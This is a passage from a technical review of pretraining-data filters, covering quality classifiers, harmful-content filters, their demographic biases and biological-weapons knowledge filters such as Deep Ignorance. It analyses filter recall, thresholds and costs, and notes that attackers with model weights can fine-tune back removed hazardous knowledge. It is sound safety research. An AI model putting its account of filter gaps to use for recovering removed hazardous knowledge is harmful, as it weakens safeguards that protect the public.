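When Su and colleagues trained on the two corpora as released, DCLM led FineWeb-Edu by 10.5 points on MMLU. That lead shrinks to 0.6 points when the rest of the pipeline is held constant. Su and colleagues estimate that FineWeb-Edu has only about 0.2 trillion unique tokens and DCLM about 1 trillion, so duplication probably explains part of the difference. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, also found a near tie in their own pipeline, where DCLM's positives scored 51.37 and a BERT classifier trained on Llama's scores got 51.28. A method that ranked pages by their similarity to benchmark questions beat both, at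 53.8.

These similar results came from very different pages. In one crawl, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers together rated 11.4 million documents as high quality, but agreed on only 10.1% of them. Su and colleagues conclude that each classifier has limited recall, which is why they combined several. But measuring recall requires true labels, which no one has for quality. Another explanation is that the classifiers measure different properties, both of which help.

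### Whether these classifiers find quality

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested whether source-based filters yield more text like the good collection, as developers often describe, and found that they don't. The team trained classifiers to separate random web text from various good collections, including DCLM's positives, and kept smaller and smaller shares of the top-scoring web text. They then trained 350-million-parameter models on what was left. As the filter became stricter, accuracy on the easier ARC questions generally rose, but the models often got worse at predicting the good collection. For two of the collections, models trained on strictly filtered text predicted the collection worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

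The reason lies in what such a classifier computes. Given equal numbers of good and web documents, an ideal classifier assigns document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where the two terms are the document's probability in the good collection and on the web. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two. Suppose one type of document makes up 10% of the good collection and 5% of the web, while another makes up 1% and 0.1%. They score 0.67 and 0.91. The classifier prefers the second type, although the first is ten times as common in the good collection, because the second is so rare on the web.

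In effect, the classifier also filters the good collection. Nait Saada and colleagues sorted one such collection by classifier score and found that stricter filtering made models steadily better at predicting its top tenth and much worse at predicting its bottom tenth. The top tenth also resembled the benchmark questions more closely, which explains why benchmark scores rose.

They then proposed a stricter definition of quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner dataset should predict the dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling the words of some documents, but not for the classifier's quality levels.

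The best reply to this criticism, from the same paper, is that the filters still improve the trained models. In one experiment, the team built a good collection large enough to train on directly, then used it to filter the web again. The model trained on the filtered web scored 53.8%, against 50.1% for the one trained on the good collection. They concluded that filtering works mainly by removing bad pages. The improvement is real, but it doesn't show that the classifier measures what its name suggests.

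Nait Saada and colleagues tested only labels based on source. A judge that reads every page can reject a bad page from a good source, so their ratio argument doesn't apply directly to FineWeb-Edu. Judges have their own biases, though. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had master's students score 100 pages with the FineWeb-Edu rubric, with three students scoring each page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the sample consisted of pages whose classifier scores changed most when a model rewrote them in the style of Wikipedia.

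### What newer corpora use

In February 2026, *propella-1* (2026) described the FineWeb-Edu pipeline as the dominant approach to model-based quality filtering. Some developers have barely changed it. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that a Japanese team kept the prompt and procedure, replaced the judge and ran the new student over 24.5 billion documents. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a similar filter for German, with Mistral Small as the judge and a linear student on the same family of encoders.

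The most common change is to ask for more than one score, since an educational page may also be outdated or full of advertising. *propella-1* replaces the single score with 18 properties. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) uses Llama 3.3 70B to score 500,000 German documents for coherence, information value and educational quality, and trains one student for each score. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) trains a student on comparisons between pairs of texts. It keeps only documents that score above the median on all three of accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, which leaves 16% of the corpus. Three unrelated scores would leave 12.5% and three identical ones 50%, so these scores measure fairly different things.

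Developers have also changed the training sample. *MiniCPM4* (2025) combines the two 2024 approaches by training a fastText classifier on positive examples that include instruction data, textbook-style material and pages with high judge scores. For *Youtu-LLM* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 labelled documents and people checked random samples. The team assembled about 600,000 examples spread evenly across subjects and quality levels.

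Two recent designs are closer to what hazard filtering requires. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes a medical corpus for which a lightweight subject classifier first cut each source to under a tenth of its size. The team then trained a separate small student model to score each property. For *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a Portuguese corpus, Qwen2.5-32B labelled 700,000 documents for both toxicity and educational quality, and the team trained small classifiers on both sets of labels.

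### How far the precedent carries to hazards

The quality filters show that a small student model can learn a complicated rubric well enough to be useful, but they leave open whether it would be accurate enough to remove a hazard.

A quality filter can miss many good pages without much harm to the model, because other good pages can replace them. If it discards one clear explanation of photosynthesis, many others remain. This is probably why two classifiers that agreed on a tenth of their selections produced equally capable models. Even the threshold can matter little. Hugging Face released a strict FineWeb-Edu of 1.3 trillion tokens and a looser one of 5.4 trillion, and Su and colleagues measured the same average score, 53.2, for models trained on either.

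When a developer filters out hazardous documents, those that remain can substitute for those removed, so removing nine copies of a dangerous protocol achieves much less if the tenth stays in. A filter with the 61% recall estimated for the FineWeb-Edu student would leave about 160,000 hazardous documents in a corpus that started with 410,000.

Hazardous pages are also much rarer than educational ones. The judge gave 9.3% of the held-out pages a score of 3 or more. Pages with the top score of 5 are closer to hazardous pages in rarity, at 0.27%, and the student gave a 5 to only one of those 125 pages. This did little harm to FineWeb-Edu, since a page that should have scored 5 but got a 3 still stayed in the corpus. A hazard filter that has to separate weapons instructions from ordinary virology would not have that margin for error.

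*FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) had a similar problem with offensive text. GPT-4o mini labelled the individual lines of 20,000 web documents, and a small encoder learned from those labels to sort lines into clean text and eight kinds of unwanted text. Models trained on the filtered text scored higher on a common-sense benchmark with up to 25% less data. But the classifier was worst at distinguishing offensive lines, which made up only 0.74% of the total, and the benchmark scores did not reveal this weakness. The team suspects that the boundaries of offensive material are hard to define.

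Feedback from benchmarks makes quality filters easy to tune. Li, Fang and colleagues found that the ranking of datasets with 400-million-parameter models largely predicted their ranking with 7-billion-parameter ones, with a correlation of 0.84. A team can therefore try dozens of filters with little compute, without knowing whether each label is right. Small models can't be used to test a hazard filter, because they don't show dangerous capabilities whether or not the filter works, so its developer has to rely more on gold labels. A language model that scored pages 0.77 points too high could still produce a good educational corpus, but if a model consistently underrated documents about one kind of weapon, the classifier trained on its labels would underrate them too.

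Hazard classifiers also need a different way to score long documents than quality classifiers do. *Edu-QuRating* split each document into 512-token chunks and averaged their scores, which makes sense for judging the quality of a whole page. But suppose a hazard classifier gave one chunk of a paper 0.9 and the other 19 chunks 0.01 each. The average would be about 0.05, and the paper would probably stay in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues avoid this by flagging a document if any one of its chunks is flagged.

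The ratio that Nait Saada and colleagues describe would also be a problem for a hazard filter trained to distinguish one source from another, such as a collection of weapons-related papers from random web pages. Such a filter would give its highest scores to text that is rare on the web and lower scores to hazardous text that reads like an ordinary forum post or news article. Dropping the web-like part of a good collection seems to help a quality filter, but a hazard filter that did the same would miss hazardous documents.

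A quality filter also will not remove hazards as a by-product. The FineWeb-Edu model predicted academic papers and Wikipedia's biology articles better than the FineWeb model did, which suggests that the filter raised the share of such text. It may have raised the share of hazardous biology too.

The quality recipe's method of taking the highest score from several classifiers suits hazards well, because a document is missed only if every classifier misses it. Three classifiers with 61% recall each would together catch 94% of hazards if their misses were independent. Classifiers trained on labels from similar language models for the same sample would share many of their misses, so the real figure would be lower. Combining classifiers also increases false positives. If all three have the same false-positive rate, the combined rate could be up to three times as high.

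## Early 2025: the same method applied to harmful web pages

Two teams used the same method as the educational filters but gave the language-model judge a rubric for harmful text. Both looked mainly for hate, sexual content, self-harm and crime, with weapons a minor part. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored the web pages they used to train a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) built HarmFormer, a student classifier designed to separate pages that discuss a harm from pages that promote it.

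### Safety Pretraining

The rubric runs from 0, for a page that suits everyone including children, to 5:

- 1 for mild profanity or a passing reference to alcohol;
- 2 for minor insults, mild medical or financial advice without a disclaimer, or a brief mention of politics or religion;
- 3 for stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, or a brief mention of weapons, self-harm or crime;
- 4 for slurs, extremist beliefs or detailed references to illegal activities;
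- 5 for hate speech, violent threats or instructions for illegal or harmful acts.

The judge gives the highest level that applies, instead of adding up points as the FineWeb-Edu judge did, and names a reason such as "hate speech" or "financial advice".

This scale measures whether a page suits a general audience, not how much it would help someone do harm. A news story that briefly mentions a bomb could score 3, while a laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous virus might score 0 because it has no profanity, violence or adult themes.

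Maini and colleagues describe their training labels in several ways. In the abstract, they mention 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, but in one passage of the main text they call the 10,000 examples "expert-annotated". According to their clearer, more detailed account of the method, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored pages from the FineWeb sample that Penedo and colleagues had used, and the team held back some of these scores as the reference for testing. The team used human scores only as a check when comparing other models with GPT-4o-mini. In the abstract of the conference version, they give neither the source of the labels nor the sample size.

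The appendix also lists far more than 10,000 training texts, including 30,000 random FineWeb pages, most of them safe, and 9,000 toxic texts from the forum 4chan and two public collections. Most examples still scored 0, so the team used class weights. For the larger encoders they tried, an error on an unsafe page counted 100 times as much as one on a safe page.

The student is gte-base, an encoder with 137 million parameters. The team retrained all its weights to sort pages into the six levels, which worked better than predicting a number and rounding it. They split long pages into chunks and kept the highest score.

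The team scored each page in the corpus with both the student and Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model prompted with the same rubric, and kept the higher score. Qwen has more than 50 times as many parameters as the student, so using it on every page gives up much of the compute saved by distillation. The team rejected Meta's small Llama models as too strict. One gave an article about robotic sunglasses a 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

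The next table compares each scorer with GPT-4o-mini on held-out pages. Recall here means the share of pages at or above a given level that the scorer also rated at or above that level.

| Scorer | Recall at level 1 | Recall at level 3 | F1 averaged over the six levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student (gte-base) | 77% | 68% | 0.41 |
| Larger student (gte-large) | 89% | 66% | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89% | 52% | 0.35 |
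| Higher of gte-base and Qwen | 95% | 75% | 0.36 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 10% | 26% | – |
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% | – |

Taking the higher score caught nearly every page that GPT-4o-mini rated as at all unsafe. It still gave a quarter of the pages at level 3 or above too low a score, though many of those probably got a 1 or 2. The published recalls are consistent with a test set containing only about 450 pages at level 1 or above and 150 at level 3 or above. If that is right, the 75% recall at level 3 or above has a margin of error of about seven points. Raising recall this way also meant that the combined scorer gave too many harmless pages a score above 0.

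Training only on pages that scored 0 made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues trained one model on the raw text and another on the score-0 pages. They taught both to refuse harmful requests, then trained them further on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals. The raw-text model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the score-0 model with 43.8%. The researchers argue that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

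The classifier was more useful for choosing pages to rewrite. Adding educational versions of pages that scored 1 to 3 lowered the rate to 33.6%. Refusal dialogues based on the worst pages, together with moral lessons, brought it to 20.0%. The full system also tagged unsafe text during training and steered the model away from the tag during generation, which brought the rate to 8.4%.

These figures measure how often a model complies with requests, not whether its answers are correct. A small model can comply with a request for a weapon design and produce a useless one, so the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is weak evidence against filters meant to remove dangerous knowledge.

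### HarmFormer and its judge

Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft label each page as safe, topical or toxic for each of five harms: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. Topical pages discuss the harm neutrally, as news reports and academic studies do, while toxic pages promote it or help with it. They aim to remove the toxic pages and keep the topical ones.

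To build a gold-labelled set for testing a judge, the team ran GPT-4o with a deliberately broad prompt over a million random web pages, which left about 50,000 candidates. They chose 491 of these across all the harms, including some unrelated pages. Two in-house experts labelled every page, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Harmful pages that the broad prompt missed had little chance of entering the set, so recall measured on it may be too high. In an earlier check, the prompt had caught all of about 200 pages, but these were probably easy to catch because the team had found them by searching for the topics in their own taxonomy.

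The judge is GPT-4o with a second, more careful prompt. This prompt contains guidelines for distinguishing between discussing and promoting harm, worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The team revised it to improve results on the expert-labelled pages, so its score of 0.83 may be slightly inflated. With the same prompt, Gemini 2 Flash scored 0.64 and Gemma 2 27B scored 0.35, so a developer who changes the judge has to test the prompt again.

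GPT-4o then labelled three million pages from three web corpora. The team discarded most of the safe pages to balance the classes and trained the student model on about 253,000 pages. The student is a Longformer, an encoder designed for long documents, with 149 million parameters and an input limit of 1,024 tokens. Five small classifiers, one for each harm, share this encoder, and each labels a page as safe, topical or toxic.

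Mendu and colleagues measured the judge against expert labels on 491 pages, and the student against the judge on about 14,000 others. They give no score for the student on the 491 expert-labelled pages.

| Toxic pages | Judge against experts: recall | Judge against experts: F1 | Student against judge: recall | Student against judge: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
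| Ideological harm | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Any harm | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The student's score of 0.85 therefore measures how well it reproduces the judge's labels and doesn't show that it is more accurate than the judge. The student adds its own errors to the judge's. The judge caught 79% of the toxic pages, so if the student caught 81% of those, it would find 64% of all toxic pages, plus any that it caught but the judge missed. For hate and violence, the same calculation gives only 27%.

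The only test set used for both the judge and the student was OpenAI's public moderation set, which has 522 harmful and 1,158 harmless short texts. The judge scored an F1 of 0.80 and the student 0.73, still better than Llama Guard's best result of 0.70. The precision and recall imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless texts and the student about 21%. At web scale, a filter with those rates would flag too many harmless pages to be useful. Ordinary pages are probably much easier to classify than these texts, but the tests don't establish how much easier.

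### Discussing harm and promoting it

One of the toxic pages in Mendu and colleagues' taxonomy gives advice on vomiting quickly without being heard. A clinic's page for the parents of a child with bulimia might describe the same behaviour as a warning sign. The two pages would use many of the same words, so a classifier that had learned to associate those words with self-harm would flag both.

They differ in purpose, which may show only in whom the page addresses or in a sentence such as "seek help if you notice this". A judge can reason about that sentence before it answers. The student has to learn from thousands of labelled pages that a few words can reverse the meaning of the rest, and those words may be missing from its input if they come after the first 1,024 tokens. The judge's labels are also least reliable in these cases, so the student learns from contradictory examples.

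News reports are especially difficult to classify. An article that quotes a racist speech contains the same hateful sentences as a page that endorses the speech, and only the attribution differs. Mendu and colleagues found that most of the student's false positives were such reports, and that the judge also made errors on them.

The judge labeled 3.9% of FineWeb pages toxic and 10.6% topical. A student that couldn't distinguish the two would remove up to 14.5% of the corpus. For hate and violence, there were about twelve topical pages for every toxic one, compared with fewer than two for sexual content. The student's F1 was lowest for hate and violence and highest for sexual content, as expected if topical pages are the main source of error.

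However, a page's purpose is often the wrong criterion for identifying hazardous weapons knowledge. The taxonomy counts ethical-hacking tutorials as topical, yet an attacker could learn the same techniques from them. A vaccine paper can explain how to grow a virus without promoting harm. A rubric for hazardous knowledge has to be based on what a reader could do with the page, and judging that takes technical expertise more than a sense of the writer's intentions.

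### Whom the filters remove

Filters that confuse a subject with a harm can also remove mentions of people associated with that subject. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. They matched names in the text to Wikidata, a public database, and sorted the people by gender and origin. The "postcolonial" origin category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They counted the mentions that each filter removed.

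| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene-word list used for the C4 corpus | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
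| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Under each of the five harm filters, a group of women lost the largest share of its mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that these filters increase the underrepresentation of vulnerable groups. The evidence is strong for women but mixed for origin, since the C4 list removed more mentions of Western men than of postcolonial men. The effect on the whole corpus was also small. Women made up 21.5% of mentions before the C4 list was applied and, by calculation from these figures, 21.2% afterward.

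Part of the gap comes from pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most frequently removed occupation among Western women, though it was not among their five most common occupations in the samples. A developer may want to remove explicit pages, but the Hatebase list's most frequent matches included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", so filtering with it would also remove pages about history and ordinary biographies.

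The quality classifiers removed more men but did little to filter out harmful text. The OpenWebText version kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the harm filters flagged, so the flagged share of the remaining text rose by about a quarter.

None of the seven filters learned from a language model's labels, so the benchmark doesn't show whether students like HarmFormer have the same bias. Labelling topical and toxic pages separately could reduce it by letting a developer keep sexual-health advice while removing pornography, if the student can learn the difference. A separate output for each harm could also help, because a developer could set a strict threshold for threats without applying it to nudity. But keeping only pages that score 0 on Maini and colleagues' scale would discard pages for briefly mentioning religion.

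The training sample also needs harmless pages about the groups at risk, similar to the hard negatives Markov and colleagues wrote about demographic groups. The gold set needs enough of these pages to measure a false-positive rate for each group. Stranisci and Hardmeier propose involving anti-discrimination organisations in the evaluation and using filters to guide human curators. Their method of counting mentions could also help check a biology filter. Counting by disease instead of gender would show whether the filter was removing most of the writing on Ebola while keeping the writing on influenza.

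## August 2025: a biology filter trained on expert papers and language-model labels

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the fullest public account of a student classifier for a hazard. A filter for dangerous knowledge needs labels based on technical expertise, and the team found these in an existing collection of biology papers. They published the training mix, the thresholds, the costs and the language models trained on the filtered text, but withheld the judge's list of hazardous topics as a precaution.

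The filter's definition of the hazard comes from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its biology part comes with 24,453 papers on subjects such as enhanced pathogens, and 66,360 papers on general biology. The questions cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon maker would need, so "hazardous" here means related to those subjects. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and a developer with a new hazard might have to spend a similar sum on gold labels.

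The filter has two stages. A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms flags every document that contains at least two of them, and the classifier then decides which flagged documents to remove. To build the list, Llama 3.3 70B extracted terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers and checked each term for relevance. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in hazardous papers. The blocklist flagged 8.4% of the documents for the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% of those for annealing, a shorter final phase with more scientific and instructional text.

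### Three sources of training documents

The classifier's training set had 198,184 documents.

| Source | Hazardous | Harmless | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold documents from WMDP | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Rewrites of gold papers | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
| Web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 | 34% |

The gold papers have the most reliable labels, and the general biology papers among them act as hard negatives. The team also added WMDP's collections on cybersecurity, physics, chemistry, economics and law as harmless examples. However, WMDP's makers used keywords to keep the hazardous topics out of the general biology papers, so the gold set probably has few harmless papers about dangerous viruses, the examples a classifier would most need.

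Nearly all the gold documents are scientific papers, but a web corpus also contains lectures, news articles and exam questions. To teach the classifier to recognise the same knowledge in other forms, the team used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each hazardous paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. For the lectures and articles, they prompted the model to keep all the technical terms and figures. They kept every version of a paper in the same split, so the test set had no rewrites of papers the classifier had trained on.

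The model also rewrote some of the general biology papers. Without these rewrites, the classifier could have learned that anything written like a lecture was hazardous. But 71% of all the rewrites were hazardous, compared with 21% of the gold documents, so the classifier could still use style to help predict the label. The rewrites also added no new subject matter. Together with the originals, they supplied 90% of the hazardous examples, all based on the same 15,231 papers.

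The web pages were meant to make the training set more like the corpus. Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 75,000 pages, of which 59,536 went into the training split. All contained enough blocklist terms to be flagged, so they resembled the pages the classifier would later judge. The team made this selection once, without the repeated rounds of active learning used for earlier filters. About 8,500 of the 75,000 pages were labelled hazardous, whereas a random sample of the same size would have contained only about 700 hazardous pages, assuming the blocklist missed no hazardous pages.

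The judge's prompt favoured removal by counting a page as hazardous if it met any one criterion or was borderline. It also instructed Llama to lean towards "hazardous" for technical text about COVID. Llama gave only a label, without reasoning. The team tuned the prompt on validation documents but gave no figure for the labels' accuracy.

The combined training set therefore mixes two definitions of "hazardous". A paper counts as hazardous if WMDP's experts put it in the hazardous collection, and a web page does if Llama labeled it as meeting a criterion on a list. A general virology page could be harmless under the first definition but borderline under the second, which counts borderline pages as hazardous.

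The calculated average length was about 6,000 tokens for the hazardous papers and about 370 for the academic documents in the annealing data, so many of the academic documents were probably abstracts. None of the three sources fully corrected this difference. An abstract can mention a dangerous experiment without explaining how to do it, and the classifier had few labelled examples of such abstracts.

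### Why the blocklist's precision fell

The team tested the blocklist on held-out documents. Its recall was 98.0% and its precision 58% on the gold documents and rewrites. When they added the web pages Llama had labelled, precision fell to 44% and recall stayed at 98%. They concluded that the blocklist was probably catching the vast majority of hazardous documents.

This fall in precision was inevitable because the blocklist had already flagged every added web page. The 6,637 pages that Llama labeled harmless therefore all counted as false positives, and the 1,027 it labeled hazardous all counted as true positives. Adding these to the counts for the other documents gives the published 44%.

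The blocklist's precision on the web is much lower than either figure. Llama judged only 11% of the flagged pages it labelled to be hazardous, which is why a second stage seemed worth building.

The 98% recall may also overstate how well the filter works, because the test used papers like those that supplied the blocklist terms, and rewrites that were supposed to preserve the terminology. It included no web pages that the blocklist had failed to flag, so it couldn't show whether any of those were hazardous. Any hazardous page the blocklist missed would go straight into the training data, because the classifier checks only what the blocklist flags.

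### A threshold of about 1%

The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, which the team chose over two older encoders after early trials. They trained it for one pass through the training set, about 3,100 steps of 64 documents each. They did little tuning, to avoid overfitting, and did not publish the finished classifier's precision or recall.

Their main classifier filter used a threshold of 0.0105, and they also trained a language model on text filtered at 0.5. The share of annealing documents removed at each threshold shows how the classifier's scores were distributed.

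| Classifier score | Share of all annealing documents | Share of those the blocklist flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 2.0% | 22% |
| 0.0105 to 0.5 | 2.9% | 31% |
| Below 0.0105 | 4.4% | 47% |

At the lower threshold, about 59% of the documents removed were ones that the classifier itself scored as more likely harmless than hazardous. Suppose its scores were true probabilities. Removing a document with score s is then worthwhile if

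s × (cost of a miss) > (1 − s) × (cost of a false alarm)

At s = 0.0105, this means a missed hazard must be at least 94 times as bad as the loss of a harmless document. The team didn't justify the threshold this way, but it fits their preference for removing too much rather than too little.

The low threshold doesn't seem to be compensating for a classifier whose scores are too low, at least for web pages. At 0.5, the classifier removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, which is 11% of those the blocklist had flagged. Llama had labelled the same share of its flagged pages hazardous. The classifier therefore removed about as many pages as Llama would have, though not necessarily the same ones.

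Scores near zero are much harder to trust. Checking whether about 1% of the documents scoring around 0.0105 are really hazardous would require labelling thousands of them, and the team did not label any of the filtered corpus to measure accuracy. The threshold is easier to interpret as a position in this classifier's ranking of documents than as a probability.

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105 more than doubled the number of annealing documents removed, which means many documents scored between the two. If the classifier had separated the classes cleanly, few documents would have scored in that range, and the choice of threshold would have mattered little.

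### What the filter removed by mistake

O'Brien and colleagues read a few randomly chosen documents that this filter had removed from the annealing data. Some were biomedical papers, including a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease. Others had nothing to do with biological weapons:

- a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID;
- an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament cancelled in 2020;
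- a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering.

Non-technical pages about the pandemic were a common type of false positive. The judge's instruction to lean towards "hazardous" on technical text about COVID may have contributed, because a classifier trained on the judge's labels can easily learn to flag COVID text whether or not it is technical. The low threshold would make this worse, since a slight resemblance to a hazardous page is enough for removal.

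Most of the documents removed from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably false positives too. The team suspects that translation exercises confused the classifier, which was trained only on English. They acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates, but a handful of examples is too few to estimate those rates.

### The cost of each step

The next table gives the computation used for the most expensive version of the filter, which ran the classifier in both phases.

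| Step | Operations (× 10¹⁹) | Share of filtering cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels | 4.5 | 17% |
| Rewriting papers | 13.3 | 51% |
| Training the classifier | 0.6 | 2% |
| Classifying pretraining documents | 6.9 | 26% |
| Classifying annealing documents | 0.8 | 3% |

Filtering took a total of 0.83% of the computation used to train the language model. About two thirds of that was for labels and rewrites, which a developer produces only once, regardless of the corpus's size. Using the blocklist alone in pretraining and the classifier only in annealing reduced the total to 0.61%.

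The team may have overstated the compute used for rewriting. They say they used Llama 3.1 8B as the rewriter, but their compute table lists the 70-billion-parameter model. If they used the smaller model, rewriting would have taken about a ninth as much compute, and the total would be closer to 0.46%.

If the judge had used as much computation per page as it did for its existing labels, labelling all 34.5 million pretraining documents that the blocklist flagged would have taken about 65% of the computation used for training. Labelling all 410 million pretraining documents would have taken nearly eight times the training computation. The student used about 1/300 of the computation the judge would have needed for each flagged document.

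The saving looks smaller when measured in GPU-hours. Filtering took about 1.5 days on 80 H100 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 used for training. Many of the GPUs may have sat idle while CPUs searched for blocklist terms. Developers who rent a GPU cluster pay for idle time too, so running the blocklist search on separate machines first would be cheaper.

### What the classifier added to the blocklist

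The team trained each language model on 550 billion tokens, in two phases that used different filters. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP questions, after dropping 405 that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second test, they showed the model each answer separately and counted the one it rated most probable as its choice. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

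The table below shows results from the paper, except those for the 0.5 threshold, which come from the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. "Classifier" means the blocklist followed by the classifier, at a threshold of 0.0105 unless the table lists another.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | WMDP, options shown | WMDP, options hidden | WMDP average | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
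|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Classifier at 0.5 | Classifier at 0.5 | 38.0% | 29.4% | 33.7% | 44.1% | 55.8% |
| Classifier | Classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 31.0% | 43.2% | 56.2% |
| Blocklist | Classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

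The blocklist alone lowered WMDP scores as much as any version with the classifier. The four strictest filters all averaged between 29.9% and 31.0%. Each WMDP score has a margin of error of about three points, and the team trained only one model per version, so the differences between these filters mean little.

The 0.5 threshold was weaker, leaving the model 8.7 points above chance on average, compared with 5.5 points at 0.0105 and 14.7 with no filter. About a third of the classifier's effect therefore came from lowering the threshold to remove documents it scored as probably harmless. Few of these may have been hazardous individually, but there were millions of them, and ordinary virology also helps a model answer WMDP questions. In a blog post about the results, O'Brien and colleagues said they had come to see removing too little as a more common problem than removing too much.

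The classifier mainly helped by keeping harmless text, returning nearly half of the flagged annealing documents to the corpus. The team also replaced removed documents with ones the classifier had cleared, so that the model would still see a similar amount of science. When the blocklist was used in pretraining, using the classifier in annealing raised MMLU from 43.2% to 44.8%.

The classifier's gain on the four general tests is larger, at 2.4 points, but most of it comes from LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage. Without LAMBADA, the gain is 0.9 points. LAMBADA scores were unstable in these experiments. The unfiltered model's score fell from 63% to 47% during annealing.

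There is no sign that the classifier helped in pretraining. At the end of that phase, EleutherAI measured MMLU scores of 41.0% for the model whose data was filtered with the classifier and 43.5% for the one that used the blocklist alone. Both models averaged about 29% on WMDP. Based on these benchmarks alone, a developer could reasonably use the blocklist for general web text and the classifier only for scientific sources, where a blocklist removes more useful material.

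However, WMDP gives the blocklist an advantage it might not have elsewhere. The blocklist's terms came from papers in the same collection used to write the WMDP questions, so it was well suited to removing the test's vocabulary. Filtering for a hazard without such distinctive terms would depend more on the classifier. The general benchmarks are also too broad to show what knowledge the model lost in a narrow field such as vaccine research.

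In the conference version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the documents the classifier scored highest were the most useful to an attacker. They further trained finished models on about 150 million tokens from the 80,000 highest-scoring annealing documents. Training on the same amount of text from WMDP's hazardous papers raised WMDP scores more, especially when the answer options were hidden. The comparison favours the papers because they include the sources of the questions. Even so, it means a high classifier score is a poor guide to how much relevant knowledge a document contains.

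After further training on up to 305 million tokens of the hazardous papers, the filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered one, while a model protected only by a safeguard added after training soon recovered its knowledge. In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the paper may still have painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering. An attacker with the weights can train a model on the missing material or put it in the prompt, and O'Brien now thinks both are more dangerous with more capable models.

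## August 2025: a small weapons-knowledge classifier compared with a large judge

In the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic described a filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They scored a large judge and a small classifier on the same test documents, then trained language models on filtered text. The small classifier came within two points of the judge on the test, yet the filter got worse when they added the judge to it. This result is easier to understand if we separate how closely a small classifier agrees with its judge from how often it is correct.

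### Fidelity and accuracy

The simplest measure of fidelity is the agreement rate, the share of documents on which student and judge give the same verdict. Suppose the judge errs on 10% of documents and the student independently disagrees with it on 10%. With yes-or-no labels, the student is right when it agrees with a correct verdict or disagrees with a wrong one:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

So the student is right on 82% of documents. Without the assumption of independence, the same two figures allow anything from 80% to 100%. At one extreme, every disagreement falls on a document the judge got right. At the other, the student disagrees with the judge only where the judge is wrong, and makes no errors at all. In general,

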